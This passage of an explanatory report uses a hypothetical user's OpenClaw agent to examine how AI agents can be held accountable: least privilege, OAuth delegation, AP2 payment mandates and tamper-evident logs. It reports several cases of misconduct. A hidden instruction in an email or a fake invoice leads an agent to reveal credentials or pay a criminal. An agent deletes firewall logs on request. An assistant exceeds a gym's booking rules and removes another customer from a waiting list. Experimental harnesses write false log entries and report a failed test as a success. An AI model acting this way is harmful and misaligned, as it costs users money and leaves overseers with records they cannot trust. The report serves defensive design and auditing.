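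The agencies ask organisations to apply least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires. Maria can do this by giving the agent a separate calendar and no access to her brokerage account. She can't do it well with her main WhatsApp account, because a linked device gets access to the whole account. OpenClaw lets her choose whose messages the agent acts on, but this is a setting on her laptop that WhatsApp doesn't enforce. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, an agent with the messaging tool can also, by default, write to other conversations and use other messaging apps.

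The agencies recommend in their guidance that people decide which actions need approval, and that an agent not take high-impact actions without it. OpenClaw can do this, but Maria would have to change the settings. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent runs commands on the user's computer without asking. She can make it ask about every command that isn't on an approved list, and answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in WhatsApp. Another mode, "auto", lets an automatic reviewer consider those commands before a person does. This is convenient, but it gives software part of a decision that the agencies want people to make.

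The logging advice is the hardest for an individual to follow. The agencies recommend comprehensive logs of prompts, tool calls and decisions, and several independent systems to check them against each other. They also say that agents shouldn't be able to write to the logs, and that a person should review any request to delete them. In one of their examples, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

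Maria could turn on OpenClaw's message records and copy the transcripts every week to a drive that she then unplugs. She could also run the agent under a separate user account, if someone helped her set it up. She couldn't operate independent monitoring systems, and she is unlikely to read the logs until something goes wrong. The agencies concede that agents' logs are often so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to find.

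In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review what they do. The advice came after an AI assistant tampered with a gym's booking system. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

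This is sound advice and requires no technical skill, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's main attraction. An agent that answers Maria's messages needs access to the account where she talks to her family, her doctor and her adviser. If she followed the advice literally, she would use OpenClaw for little more than the calendar.

### Full control, but weak evidence

Maria has more control over this agent than over any of the commercial ones. She decides what it records and how long it keeps the records, and she can read them all without asking a company. She can stop the agent by closing the gateway or by unlinking the laptop from WhatsApp on her phone. If she were in hospital, her son could switch off the laptop without first getting a company to recognise his power of attorney. She or her son would still have to revoke any credentials the agent held for other services, since a malicious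 skill might have copied them.

The same control makes Maria's records weak evidence in a dispute. Suppose the agent agrees to pay the roofer $6,000, and Maria says she told it to offer no more than $5,000. Her transcript supports her, but the roofer can point out that she had weeks to edit it. Zhao's proof that an audited party's own records can't rule out a violation applies to Maria here, as it did to the companies in the earlier cases. Showing that the file was well protected from the agent wouldn't help her much, because the roofer's objection is that she could have edited it herself.

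Maria would need a copy that she couldn't have changed. The messages on the roofer's phone would show what the agent offered him, but not what Maria had told it to offer. WhatsApp can't read her instruction, so it can't provide a copy. If she used a model on a provider's servers, the provider received the instruction in a prompt and may still have it. If she ran the model at home to protect her privacy, there may be no other copy.

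She could create one by sending her son the transcript every week. That would make later changes easy to spot, though it wouldn't prove that the first version was accurate. Constellation Network's *Your Agent Ran All Night. Do You Know What It Did?* announces a free audit add-on for OpenClaw that records far more than the built-in ledger, but the add-on also stores its data on the user's own machine.

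Maria, rather than a provider, would also have to preserve these records once she could reasonably expect a lawsuit. OpenClaw would keep deleting its log files after a day and its audit entries after 30 days, so once the roofer mentions a lawyer, she should copy the whole folder before doing anything else.

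## Agent identity and delegated authority: the IETF draft and signed payment mandates

Maria's OpenClaw transcript is weak evidence because she could have edited it. A record of what she allowed the agent to do, made by another company before the agent acted, would be stronger evidence. Her broker could keep such a record for the fund sale, but only if its systems can determine that an agent is acting, that it acts for Maria, and what limits she set. Engineers are building this capability on OAuth, a standard that apps have used since 2012 to get limited access to people's accounts. For payments, a newer protocol called AP2 adds statements that the user signs digitally.

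### Passwords and access tokens

The simplest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the password. The broker then sees an ordinary login by Maria and can't tell her orders from her agent's. The agent can do everything she can, including emptying the account. To stop the agent, she has to change the password, which also cuts off any other software that uses it. An agent that works in a browser where she has already logged in, such as Perplexity's Comet, also looks much like Maria to a website.

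Many developers instead use an API key, a long string of characters that gives software access to a service. Maria could cancel a key without changing her password, but anyone who copies the key can use it, usually until someone cancels it. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because a key doesn't show which software is using it.

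An access token avoids most of these problems. It comes from an authorization server, the computer that issues permissions for a service, and it represents Maria's delegation, her grant of limited authority to the agent. She would connect her agent to her broker like this:

1. The agent works out what access it needs and sends Maria to the broker's authorization server in her web browser.
2. Maria signs in there, so the agent never sees her password. The server shows her what the agent wants to do, and she approves.
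3. The server sends the agent a code through her browser. The agent exchanges the code for a token and has to prove its own identity to get it.
4. The token contains an identifier for the agent, another for Maria, the service that should accept it, the kinds of action it permits (its scope) and an expiry time.
5. The agent presents the token with each order. The broker checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the order.
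6. If Maria revokes the agent's access, the authorization server stops issuing new tokens, and the broker should reject the existing one.

Kasselman and colleagues add that the AI model must never have access to the agent's credentials. Otherwise, a hidden instruction in an email could make the model reveal them. The software around the model attaches the token to each request instead.

The broker can identify an agent more reliably this way than a shop can from a browser's user-agent string, because an agent that proves its identity with a secret key is much harder to imitate. This works only where the service chooses to issue tokens, so it doesn't settle whether agents must identify themselves to a shop that wants to keep them out.

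Tokens also change what counts as approval. According to Kasselman and colleagues, a tap on "approve" in the agent's app is not authorization by itself, and the agent must tie it to a permission from the authorization server. For example, the broker could notify Maria on her phone and have her approve the sale in the broker's own app. The broker would then have a record of her approval that the agent's provider didn't write. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that this part needs more work, because the protocol they suggest is a poor fit when approval becomes necessary mid-task.

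### When one agent passes work to another

Maria's agent might split the errand between sub-agents, sending one to find the roofer's invoice in her email and another to place the order with her broker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes five layers of authority: the person, the organisation that sets up the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools they call. Authority should never grow as it passes down these layers. The sub-agent that searches her email, for instance, doesn't need permission to trade.

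This doesn't work if the sub-agents use the main agent's credentials, because every request then looks to the broker as if it came from the main agent. An engineer explained this problem at a July 2026 standards meeting whose notes the IETF published. If a sub-agent sells the wrong fund, the broker's log will correctly show Maria and her main agent, but not which sub-agent made the mistake or what the main agent had asked it to do.

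Other participants replied that OAuth already has ways to prevent this sharing. The main agent can exchange its token at the authorization server for a narrower one that only the sub-agent can use. The new token can list the earlier agents in the chain, but a service may treat that list only as background information when it decides whether to allow a request.

A company can use a transaction token inside its own systems to fix details such as the amount. A thief who copied one from the broker's internal logs couldn't use it to place a larger order.

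A complete chain of tokens still can't show that Maria wanted a particular action. Suppose a criminal emails her a fake invoice with a hidden instruction for the agent to pay a different account. The agent may then use its authority over her money on behalf of the criminal, who has none. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. Her bank would see a valid token, the right agent and the right customer.

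The *Authorization Architectures* review therefore recommends checking every tool call instead of broadly trusting an agent once it has logged in. The check would also consider where the idea for the action came from. An instruction that first appeared in an incoming email should carry less weight than one from Maria.

### The IETF draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. Its WIMSE working group deals with how pieces of software prove their identity to each other and is preparing a document on AI agents called draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

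The draft aims to show how existing standards can cover agents and where they fall short. At a June meeting, whose minutes appear in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), its authors criticised the tendency to invent new "AI" protocols when AI is software like any other. They propose that each agent have a unique identifier and a short-lived credential that proves the identifier is its own. OAuth tokens would determine what the agent may do, and monitoring would reveal misuse. Four of the six authors work for companies that sell identity or security products, and the other two work for Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI.

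The first version of the draft came out on 2 March 2026, according to IAMDevBox, a website for developers. The working group adopted the document after its July meeting, and the status page for Kasselman and colleagues' version shows that draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it by 9 September. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it. The authors intended the July version to be informational, and IETF policy is to cite such drafts only as work in progress.

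Most speakers at the July meeting supported the draft, but one opposed adopting it at that point because he thought it conflated definitions. Another participant doubted that every agent fits the draft's category of "workload", roughly a running program with its own identity. The draft also relied on several WIMSE documents that were unfinished.

### Seven audit fields and a missing recipient

Under the draft, organisations must keep durable logs of each decision to allow or refuse an agent's request, and of later steps such as revoking its access. The records must contain at least seven kinds of information. For Maria's fund sale, the broker's entry might look like this:

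| Minimum field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| The agent's verified identifier | Maria's agent |
| The user or system it acts for | Maria |
| The tool or resource | The broker's order service |
| The action requested and the decision | Place a sell order; allowed |
| The time and an identifier linking related records | 10.14 on 3 June; request 8841 |
| Any security assessment that influenced the decision | No known problem with the agent's software |
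| Any revocation or other remedy, and its cause | None |

This would improve on the order record that US securities rules require, which has no separate entry for a customer's agent. The draft also requires the records to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected, but doesn't prescribe a method. It leaves the retention period to each organisation's security policy. It recommends that operators be able to reconstruct everything an agent did in a task, but gives users like Maria no equivalent access.

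The entry doesn't include the fund's name or the $5,000. Zhao points out that the minimum fields cover the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore record "make a payment; allowed" whether the money went to the roofer or to a thief. Organisations can add the payee and the amount, but the draft doesn't require them to.

Zhao proposes adding these details to the minimum fields and tying each approval to the exact details it covers. This would sometimes conflict with privacy, because a log of everyone Maria emails would reveal a lot about her life. Kasselman and colleagues want tokens to disclose as little personal information as possible. For payments, the conflict is small because the bank has to know the payee and amount anyway.

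On 1 September, someone started a thread on an IETF mailing list about tying OAuth permissions to the specific details of a tool call (IETF, 2026). The thread received more than a dozen messages in three days.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a US government centre that works with companies on practical security, raised related questions in a February 2026 concept paper. It asked how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, how an agent can prove its authority for one specific action, and how a log can reliably link that action to a person's approval. The centre did not answer these questions in the paper, but proposed a demonstration project and invited comments. The paper focused on agents inside organisations, so it is more relevant to the adviser's firm than to Maria.

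South and colleagues had proposed a partial answer in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025). Their design uses three digital credentials. The first identifies the user, the second describes the agent and its limits, and the third, a delegation token, links the other two and states what the user allows. A service could then verify who had authorised the agent, even if it had never dealt with the agent's provider.

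They also suggest translating a user's ordinary instructions into precise access rules that a person can check. That would help with the missing details, but the translation can go wrong. If Maria says "don't spend too much on the roof", someone still has to choose a number, and she has to notice if it is wrong.

### Paying the roofer with AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, puts the missing payment details in signed statements. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which describes the current version, calls these statements mandates. A checkout mandate covers what Maria is buying and goes to the seller, while a payment mandate covers how she pays and goes to the companies that handle the money.

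Suppose the roofer sends his invoices through a payment company that supports AP2, and Maria wants to pay the $5,000 with her debit card. If she is available when the invoice arrives, the payment goes like this:

1. The roofer's payment company sends her agent a signed checkout that lists the work and the price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that an AI model isn't allowed to operate.
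3. Maria reads the mandates and confirms with her fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both of them.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that stores her card details. That company checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the roofer's payment company, which checks that the mandate matches the checkout and starts the payment.
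6. The card processor checks the payment mandate and returns a signed receipt. The roofer's payment company returns its own.

If Maria expects to be away, she can sign "open" mandates in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the limits they can contain. She could name the roofer, cap the payment at $5,000, choose the card and set an end date. When the invoice arrives, the agent signs the final, "closed" mandates with its own key, and the other companies check them against her limits. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another program can't use them.

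AP2 was designed for shopping, so an open checkout mandate identifies acceptable items by codes such as a shop's stock numbers. These codes suit a pair of shoes better than a roof repair. If the roofer's payment company can't tell whether the invoice fits Maria's limits, it can require her to approve it herself.

| Signed record | Who signs it | Who may have a copy | What it helps prove |
|---|---|---|---|
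| Checkout | The roofer's payment company | Maria's agent; the roofer's side | The work and price on the invoice |
| Open checkout mandate, if Maria is away | Maria, or her agent's provider | Maria's agent; the roofer's side | Which seller and items she allowed |
| Open payment mandate, if Maria is away | Maria, or her agent's provider | Maria's agent; the card companies | Her limits on payee, amount and date |
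| Closed checkout mandate | Maria or the provider if she is present; otherwise her agent | Maria's agent; the roofer's side | That her side accepted this invoice |
| Closed payment mandate | Maria or the provider if she is present; otherwise her agent | Maria's agent; the card companies | That her side authorised $5,000 to the roofer |
| Receipts | The roofer's payment company; the card processor | Maria's agent; the companies involved | Whether they accepted the mandates |

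### What the mandates prove in a dispute

Suppose the roofer's payment company charges Maria $6,000. Her open payment mandate shows a limit of $5,000, so the company that stores her card details should have refused the payment. If the roofer says the price never included the gutters, the signed checkout will show whether he listed them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared format for shopping by agents, requires the signature on Maria's side to cover the seller's signature too when companies use it with AP2. This makes it hard for either side to substitute a different invoice later.

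The mandates are much weaker evidence of what Maria understood. A signature shows that a particular key signed a particular text, but not that she read it, although the AP2 specification says the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user "saw" once the checks succeed. If a fake invoice fooled both Maria and her agent, she could sign a valid mandate to pay a criminal, and her bank might use it as evidence against her.

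It also matters whose key signed the mandate. In one version of AP2, the agent's provider signs with its own key after Maria approves. The provider may also run the trusted surface, and the specification allows one company to perform all the roles. The mandate is then only the provider's claim that she approved. Zhao identified the same weakness in records that an audited party writes about itself.

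Such a mandate still has some value, because the provider can't change the copies that other companies already hold. But if Maria says she never approved the payment, she needs a system in which only her own device can sign for her.

AP2 leaves the dispute procedure and the rules for storing and retrieving mandates to others. The agent is the only possible source of copies that the specification lists on Maria's side, so she should save her own before she closes her account with the agent's provider. AP2 also doesn't yet define how one agent can pass a mandate to another. Because it covers only payments, a dispute about the fund sale would still depend on the broker's token and log.

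The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the example next to the definition gives it as 100.50. A developer who followed the wrong convention could turn Maria's $5,000 limit into $50 or $500,000.

### Broad permissions and too many prompts

A token can give an agent almost as much access as a password if the service offers only broad permissions. A broker might have a single permission called "trade", so Maria couldn't allow one $5,000 sale without allowing every other trade. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that agents request the minimum access they need, but don't specify how an agent turns a task like "pay the roofer" into a list of permissions.

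Standards for narrower permissions already exist. A 2023 extension to OAuth lets an agent request permission for a specific amount and payee, and AP2's mandates can contain similar limits. But each service has to support these standards. Until Maria's broker does, a separate account holding only $5,000 may protect her better than a token.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Maria might reasonably let her agent read her email and write to the roofer, but then it could tell him what it read about her heart condition. *Authorization Architectures* identifies limiting such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems.

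Narrower permissions also mean more prompts, and Maria may start approving them without reading them. Zhao proposes letting people approve a defined batch of actions at once. For example, Maria could approve payments to five named suppliers, and an auditor could still check every payment against her list.

AP2's open mandates work in a similar way, and can include a total budget and a maximum number of payments. However, the agent must not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one, so that a single permission can't cover several different purchases. The rule relies on the agent's compliance, so card companies would need to keep their own count to catch an agent that broke it. A cautious seller could also bring the prompts back by asking Maria to confirm every purchase.

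### How quickly can Maria cut the agent off?

If the broker checks only a token's digital signature and expiry time, a revoked token keeps working until it expires. Checking the token with the authorization server every time an order arrives is slower, but it makes revocation almost immediate.

Kasselman and colleagues' main remedy is to make credentials expire quickly. If each token lasts five minutes, a revoked agent can keep acting for five minutes at most. That is a reasonable limit for reading a calendar, but an agent could place many trades in that time. For trades and payments, the broker should check with the authorization server each time that the token is still valid, even if this slows orders slightly.

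They also describe an alert system in which one company can notify others that it has revoked an agent's access. Companies don't have to subscribe to these alerts, but those that receive one must act on it without undue delay. AP2 recommends that open mandates last no longer than the task requires, and those in its examples expire after an hour. None of these measures can reverse a sale the broker has already executed.

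Maria's son would need more time, because the IETF draft covers users and systems that delegate authority to agents but doesn't address someone who manages another person's affairs. The agent's token might keep working while the broker's staff examined his power of attorney.

### Can companies track Maria through her agent?

An agent that always uses the same identifier is easier to audit, but also easier to track. If Maria is the only person who uses her agent, its identifier reveals as much as her name would. Two shops that received it could combine their records of what she bought.

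Kasselman and colleagues recommend tokens that work with only one service and contain little personal data. A token can also be a meaningless string, so the service has to request the details it needs from the authorization server. OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard based on OAuth, lets the server give each service a different identifier for the same person.

AP2 reduces tracking by letting the agent hide parts of a mandate. If Maria approved three roofers, her agent could show the chosen roofer that he was on her list without revealing the other two.

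Investigators could still connect Maria's different identifiers through the authorization server, which has them all. This is a sensible compromise for fraud cases, but the company that runs the server can see which services she uses. The privacy risk is greatest if one large company handles sign-ins for many services.

### How far these designs are in use

OAuth is widely used, but many of the tools that agents use don't support it. IAMDevBox cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers (programs that connect agents to other services), which found that 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are second-hand, and they count each server equally no matter how many people use it, so they may not reflect the services that handle most of the traffic.

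The *Authorization Architectures* review of 89 sources similarly found few documented deployments that could reliably trace an agent's important actions to a person, keep them within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest them later.

AP2 is also at an early stage. Developers can download working examples, and the Universal Commerce Protocol includes AP2 as an optional extension, which is active only if both the seller and the agent's platform support it. There appears to be no public count of payments made with mandates.

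A roofer who emails his invoices and takes bank transfers is unlikely to adopt it early. Maria's agent would probably have to pay him through her bank, and the best independent evidence of her limits would be whatever spending cap the bank had let her set.

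## Tamper-evident logs: what they prove and what they cannot

A spending cap at the bank would show the most that Maria's agent could have paid, but not what it did. She needs a log for that, and anyone who relies on the log later will want to know whether someone has changed it. The IETF draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident logs but doesn't prescribe a method. Most designs for agents use a hash chain.

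### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any data, from one word to a whole film, into a fixed-length number called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. Most of these designs use SHA-256, which produces 256-bit (32-byte) hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

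In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)`

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Because h_2 depends on h_1, h_3 on h_2, and so on, each hash depends on every earlier record.

SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, but a toy hash function shows the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the dollar amount in the record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first record uses 0 as the previous hash.

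| Record | Amount | Hash | Hash if someone changes record 2 to $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sell part of the fund | $5,000 | 15 | 15 |
| 2. Pay the roofer | $5,000 | 480 | 483 |
| 3. Buy a tarpaulin | $40 | 962 | 58 |

For record 2, 31 × 15 + 5,000 is 5,465, which leaves a remainder of 480. If someone changes the payment to $6,000, the remainder is 483 and no longer matches the stored hash. If they also replace the stored 480 with 483, the third hash no longer matches, because it should now be 58 and the log still has 962.

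The toy function is easy to cheat because a payment of $5,997 also gives 480, so a forger could substitute that amount without breaking the chain. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind, but AI has begun to find flaws in other cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither target is a hash function, and the attacks don't affect systems in use. Still, a log that has to last for years should allow its hash function to be replaced.

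### Rewriting the log or cutting off its end

Suppose the agent's provider holds the whole log and wants to change the payment to $6,000. It edits record 2, then replaces the second hash with 483 and the third with 58. Every link is now correct, and someone who sees only the new version can't tell that the log was changed. A computer can recalculate the hashes quickly even in a long log.

Deleting records from the end of the log takes even less work. If the provider deletes the tarpaulin record, the two remaining records still have the correct hashes, 15 and 480. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI used in genetic design, explains that if a chain is valid, any unbroken run of records from its start is also a valid chain, so a log with its end missing looks like a shorter log.

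Records can also go missing by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that the software authorising an agent's actions depends on databases and networks, and that complete records are hardest to keep when these are under stress. Some designs let an action proceed even when logging fails. For payments, waiting until the record is stored would be safer, but a logging fault would then stop the agent.

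A checkpoint guards against rewriting and cutting. It is a copy of the latest hash and the record count, kept by someone other than the provider. If Maria's son has a note that reads "3 records, last hash 962", the provider can't pass off the version whose last hash is 58 or the one with two records as the original. He can keep the note without seeing any of the records. With the note alone, he could detect that the log had changed, but he would need a copy of the original to find out how.

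A checkpoint protects only the records that existed when someone made it. If the provider sends one every midnight, it can rewrite the record of an afternoon payment until then. Whoever holds the checkpoint also has to be independent of the provider. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log within the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but people still have to trust the operator. Write-once storage, which the SEC accepts from brokers, makes rewriting harder. Including a secret key in the hash calculation stops an intruder who doesn't have the key from changing records undetected, but it doesn't stop a provider that has the key.

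The provider could also keep two logs and show one to Maria and the other to her bank. Each log's chain would be valid, so Maria and the bank would discover the deception only by comparing checkpoints.

### Proving that one record is in a large log

Suppose Maria wants to prove that one payment is in a log of a million records. With a plain hash chain, she would need a hash for every later record. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, called the root.

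```
              root = H(A, B)
             /              \
       A = H(a, b)       B = H(c, d)
        /      \          /      \
       a        b        c        d
     sale    payment  tarpaulin  email
```

The small letters are the hashes of the four records. To prove that the payment is in the log, the provider gives Maria the hashes a and B. She hashes the payment record herself to get b, combines it with a to get A, and combines A with B to get the root. If this root matches one that her son already holds, the payment was in the log when he received that root.

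A proof for a log of four records needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a plain chain, the proof for a record near the start would take more than 33 megabytes. Maria also doesn't have to see anyone else's records.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested a system that combines these techniques. Each time an agent uses a tool, the system can record:

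- the action the model proposed
- the rules that checked it, and their verdicts
- any human approval, including the prompt the person saw
- the command that ran
- what changed as a result
- the sources the agent had used
- the versions of the software
- the agent that delegated the work, if there was one

The recorder stores this content separately from the log and encrypts it when the operator wants to limit disclosure. The log contains short records, each with a hash of the content, the time, the tool's name and the link to the previous record. After every 100 records, the recorder builds a Merkle tree with root M_t and applies the same chain formula to the batch, calculating R_t = H(M_t, R_(t-1)). It publishes R_t on a blockchain, a public database that many computers maintain together, so the checkpoint is outside the operator's control.

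The researchers simulated four kinds of tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. Ordinary logs without hashes detected none of it.

| Tampering | Hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With blockchain checkpoints too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

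There were no false alarms. The chain alone missed changes to the last record because each record contains only its predecessor's hash, so no record holds the hash of the last one. The 90% figure also overstates the protection the plain chain gives, because the simulated attacker evidently didn't recalculate the later hashes. An attacker who did could have defeated the plain chain every time. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that once an intruder takes over, detecting that the end of the log is missing requires copies kept elsewhere, and nobody can trust what the log records after that point.

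The system adds little overhead. Recording an event typically took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder was preparing a blockchain transaction. Someone waiting for an agent to load a web page wouldn't notice the delay. These figures come from artificial workloads, but a replay of 38 events from a real coding agent showed a similar pattern.

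At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing a checkpoint after every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent acts once a second, this leaves up to 100 seconds of events unprotected at any time. Publishing after every 10 events would shorten that to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

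A blockchain isn't always worth the trouble. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two firms that deal with each other regularly could agree on a timestamping service, which certifies that a hash existed at a certain time. The researchers compared these options in theory but didn't test them against each other. The blockchain is most useful to people like Maria and the roofer, who wouldn't think to choose a neutral record-keeper before a dispute. Even then, it holds only a hash of the log, so if the provider loses the content, Maria can prove that a log existed but not what was in it.

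### A proposed record format

Two companies can both keep good hash chains and still be unable to read each other's logs. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common format with twelve mandatory fields. For Maria's payment, they could look like this:

| Fields | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Record number, session number, time | Record 4 of this session; 10.14 on 3 June |
| Agent, software version | Maria's agent, version 2.1.0 |
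| Type of action, details | Tool call; payment tool, with a hash of the payee and amount |
| Outcome | Success |
| Trust level | L2: an outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity |
| Phase | Written before the payment |
| Previous record's number and hash | Record 3 and its hash |

Sharif added the phase field in August 2026, after developers pointed out that a log written after an action can't prove that anyone checked the action beforehand. For systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the draft requires one record before each payment and expects another afterwards. Whoever writes the log could still label a record made after the payment as one made before it, so a cautious operator would add the optional timestamp from an outside service.

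Agents at the two lowest trust levels may write their own logs. For agents at higher levels, the draft recommends logging by a separate component, such as a gateway that all their requests pass through.

The log contains hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs rather than the text, so a reader can't see directly whom the agent paid. If Maria has an exact copy of the payment details, she can hash it and check for a match. But a stranger who suspects that she paid a particular roofer a round sum could try every likely amount the same way in moments, so plain hashes protect short, predictable details poorly.

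The draft isn't an adopted standard. The status page for Sharif's first version lists it as an individual document with no working group, and the current version expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone renews it. The draft also wrongly gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duty, although the EU had already postponed that date, and wrongly describes the international standard on AI logging as one on life-cycle processes, so companies shouldn't rely on its tables of legal compliance.

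Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) address the same problem in another individual draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. Kühlewind also edits a proposal for a group on the subject, which the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) page still listed as "Proposed" in May.

### An intact log can be incomplete or false

A hash chain with an independent checkpoint shows that nobody has changed the records since the checkpoint (integrity). It doesn't show that every action has a record (completeness) or that the records match what happened (truth). If the agent pays $6,000 and writes "$5,000", the chain will preserve the wrong amount.

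Dai, Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Hearsay* (2026) with a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. They added a hash chain to the harness's log, then made the harness write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

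Logs can be incomplete even when no one means to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in those logs showed that they were missing.

Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they kept a second log outside the harness. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started, and the files it changed. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 deliberate falsehoods. In a further test, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered logs and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean ones. The tasks were short programming jobs, so the exact rates may not carry over to payments.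 Of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined, none kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

The model provider's records can also be used to check a log. In that further test, the provider's stored copies of all 708 exchanges matched the second log exactly. This check would help Maria if she used OpenClaw with a provider's model. With a commercial agent, one company may hold both records, in which case comparing them would prove much less.

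A record of the conversation with the model isn't enough if the harness gives the model false information. Dai and colleagues had a harness report a failed test as a success to both the model and the conversation log. Only the record of the program that had run showed that the test had failed. For Maria's payment, the equivalent record is the bank's.

### Six claims and the evidence they need

Providers and deployers make broad promises about their agents, but a log can confirm or refute a promise only if the promise is specific enough. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The company has to settle these before anyone looks at the records. The table summarises how Zhao applies the method to six common claims.

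| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records whose versions of the model, tools and controls match the documents | Whether documents about the model also describe the system's controls |
| "Every external action is logged." | A two-way comparison with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action avoided every recorded route |
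| "A person approves every external transmission." | A permission from the authorization server that a user approved, covering the exact details and valid at the time | What the person understood; who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy in force, checked against the evidence for logging and approval | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information" |
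| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a record the agent doesn't write | Events that no second record covers; whether tampering is impossible |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The version tested, results for each data source, a simple baseline, and a repeatable test | Whether the result holds in a new setting |

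Zhao illustrates the last claim with a set of rules for detecting over-privilege, which means that an agent has more access than its task requires. The rules scored 0.654 out of 1 overall on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, only slightly better than the 0.601 from flagging every agent. Their scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on where the data came from.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy: supported, contradicted or undecidable. Suppose a provider says that Maria approved every payment in June, but the authorization server has lost its records for one hour of that month. Whether she approved a payment made in that hour is undecidable if no other record shows an approval. The gap does not prove a violation, although losing the records is itself a failure.

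Contradicting the claim requires less evidence than supporting it. One payment by the agent is enough to contradict it, given a complete list of approvals that doesn't include that payment. Supporting it requires evidence about every payment, including any the agent failed to log.

### Why the second record must come from someone else

Suppose the provider's log lists three payments in June and the bank's lists four. If the agent never logged the fourth, the provider's signatures and checkpoints would be valid anyway, so Zhao's proof about an audited party's own records still applies.

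Comparing the log with the bank's list reveals the missing payment. An auditor would look for each of the bank's payments in the log to find omissions, then look for each logged payment in the bank's list to find payments that the agent recorded but never made. Financial auditors have long tested companies' books this way, using outside sources such as confirmations from third parties.

The comparison works only if the bank can tell the agent's payments from Maria's. In Zhao's example, a mail gateway recorded four emails and the agent's log had three, but the gateway identified only the account. A person might have sent the fourth email from that account, so it was impossible to tell whether the agent had sent it. Giving the agent its own token or account would usually solve this problem.

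Each outside record also covers only its own channel. The bank's records wouldn't show a payment from a card at another bank, and the mail server's wouldn't show a WhatsApp message or a web form. It is even harder to check what the agent read. The email company may have recorded that something opened a message, but nobody outside the agent's provider is likely to know which parts of it reached the model. Zhao's model also assumes that the independent writer keeps accurate records, which a bank usually does but a small merchant may not.

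### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

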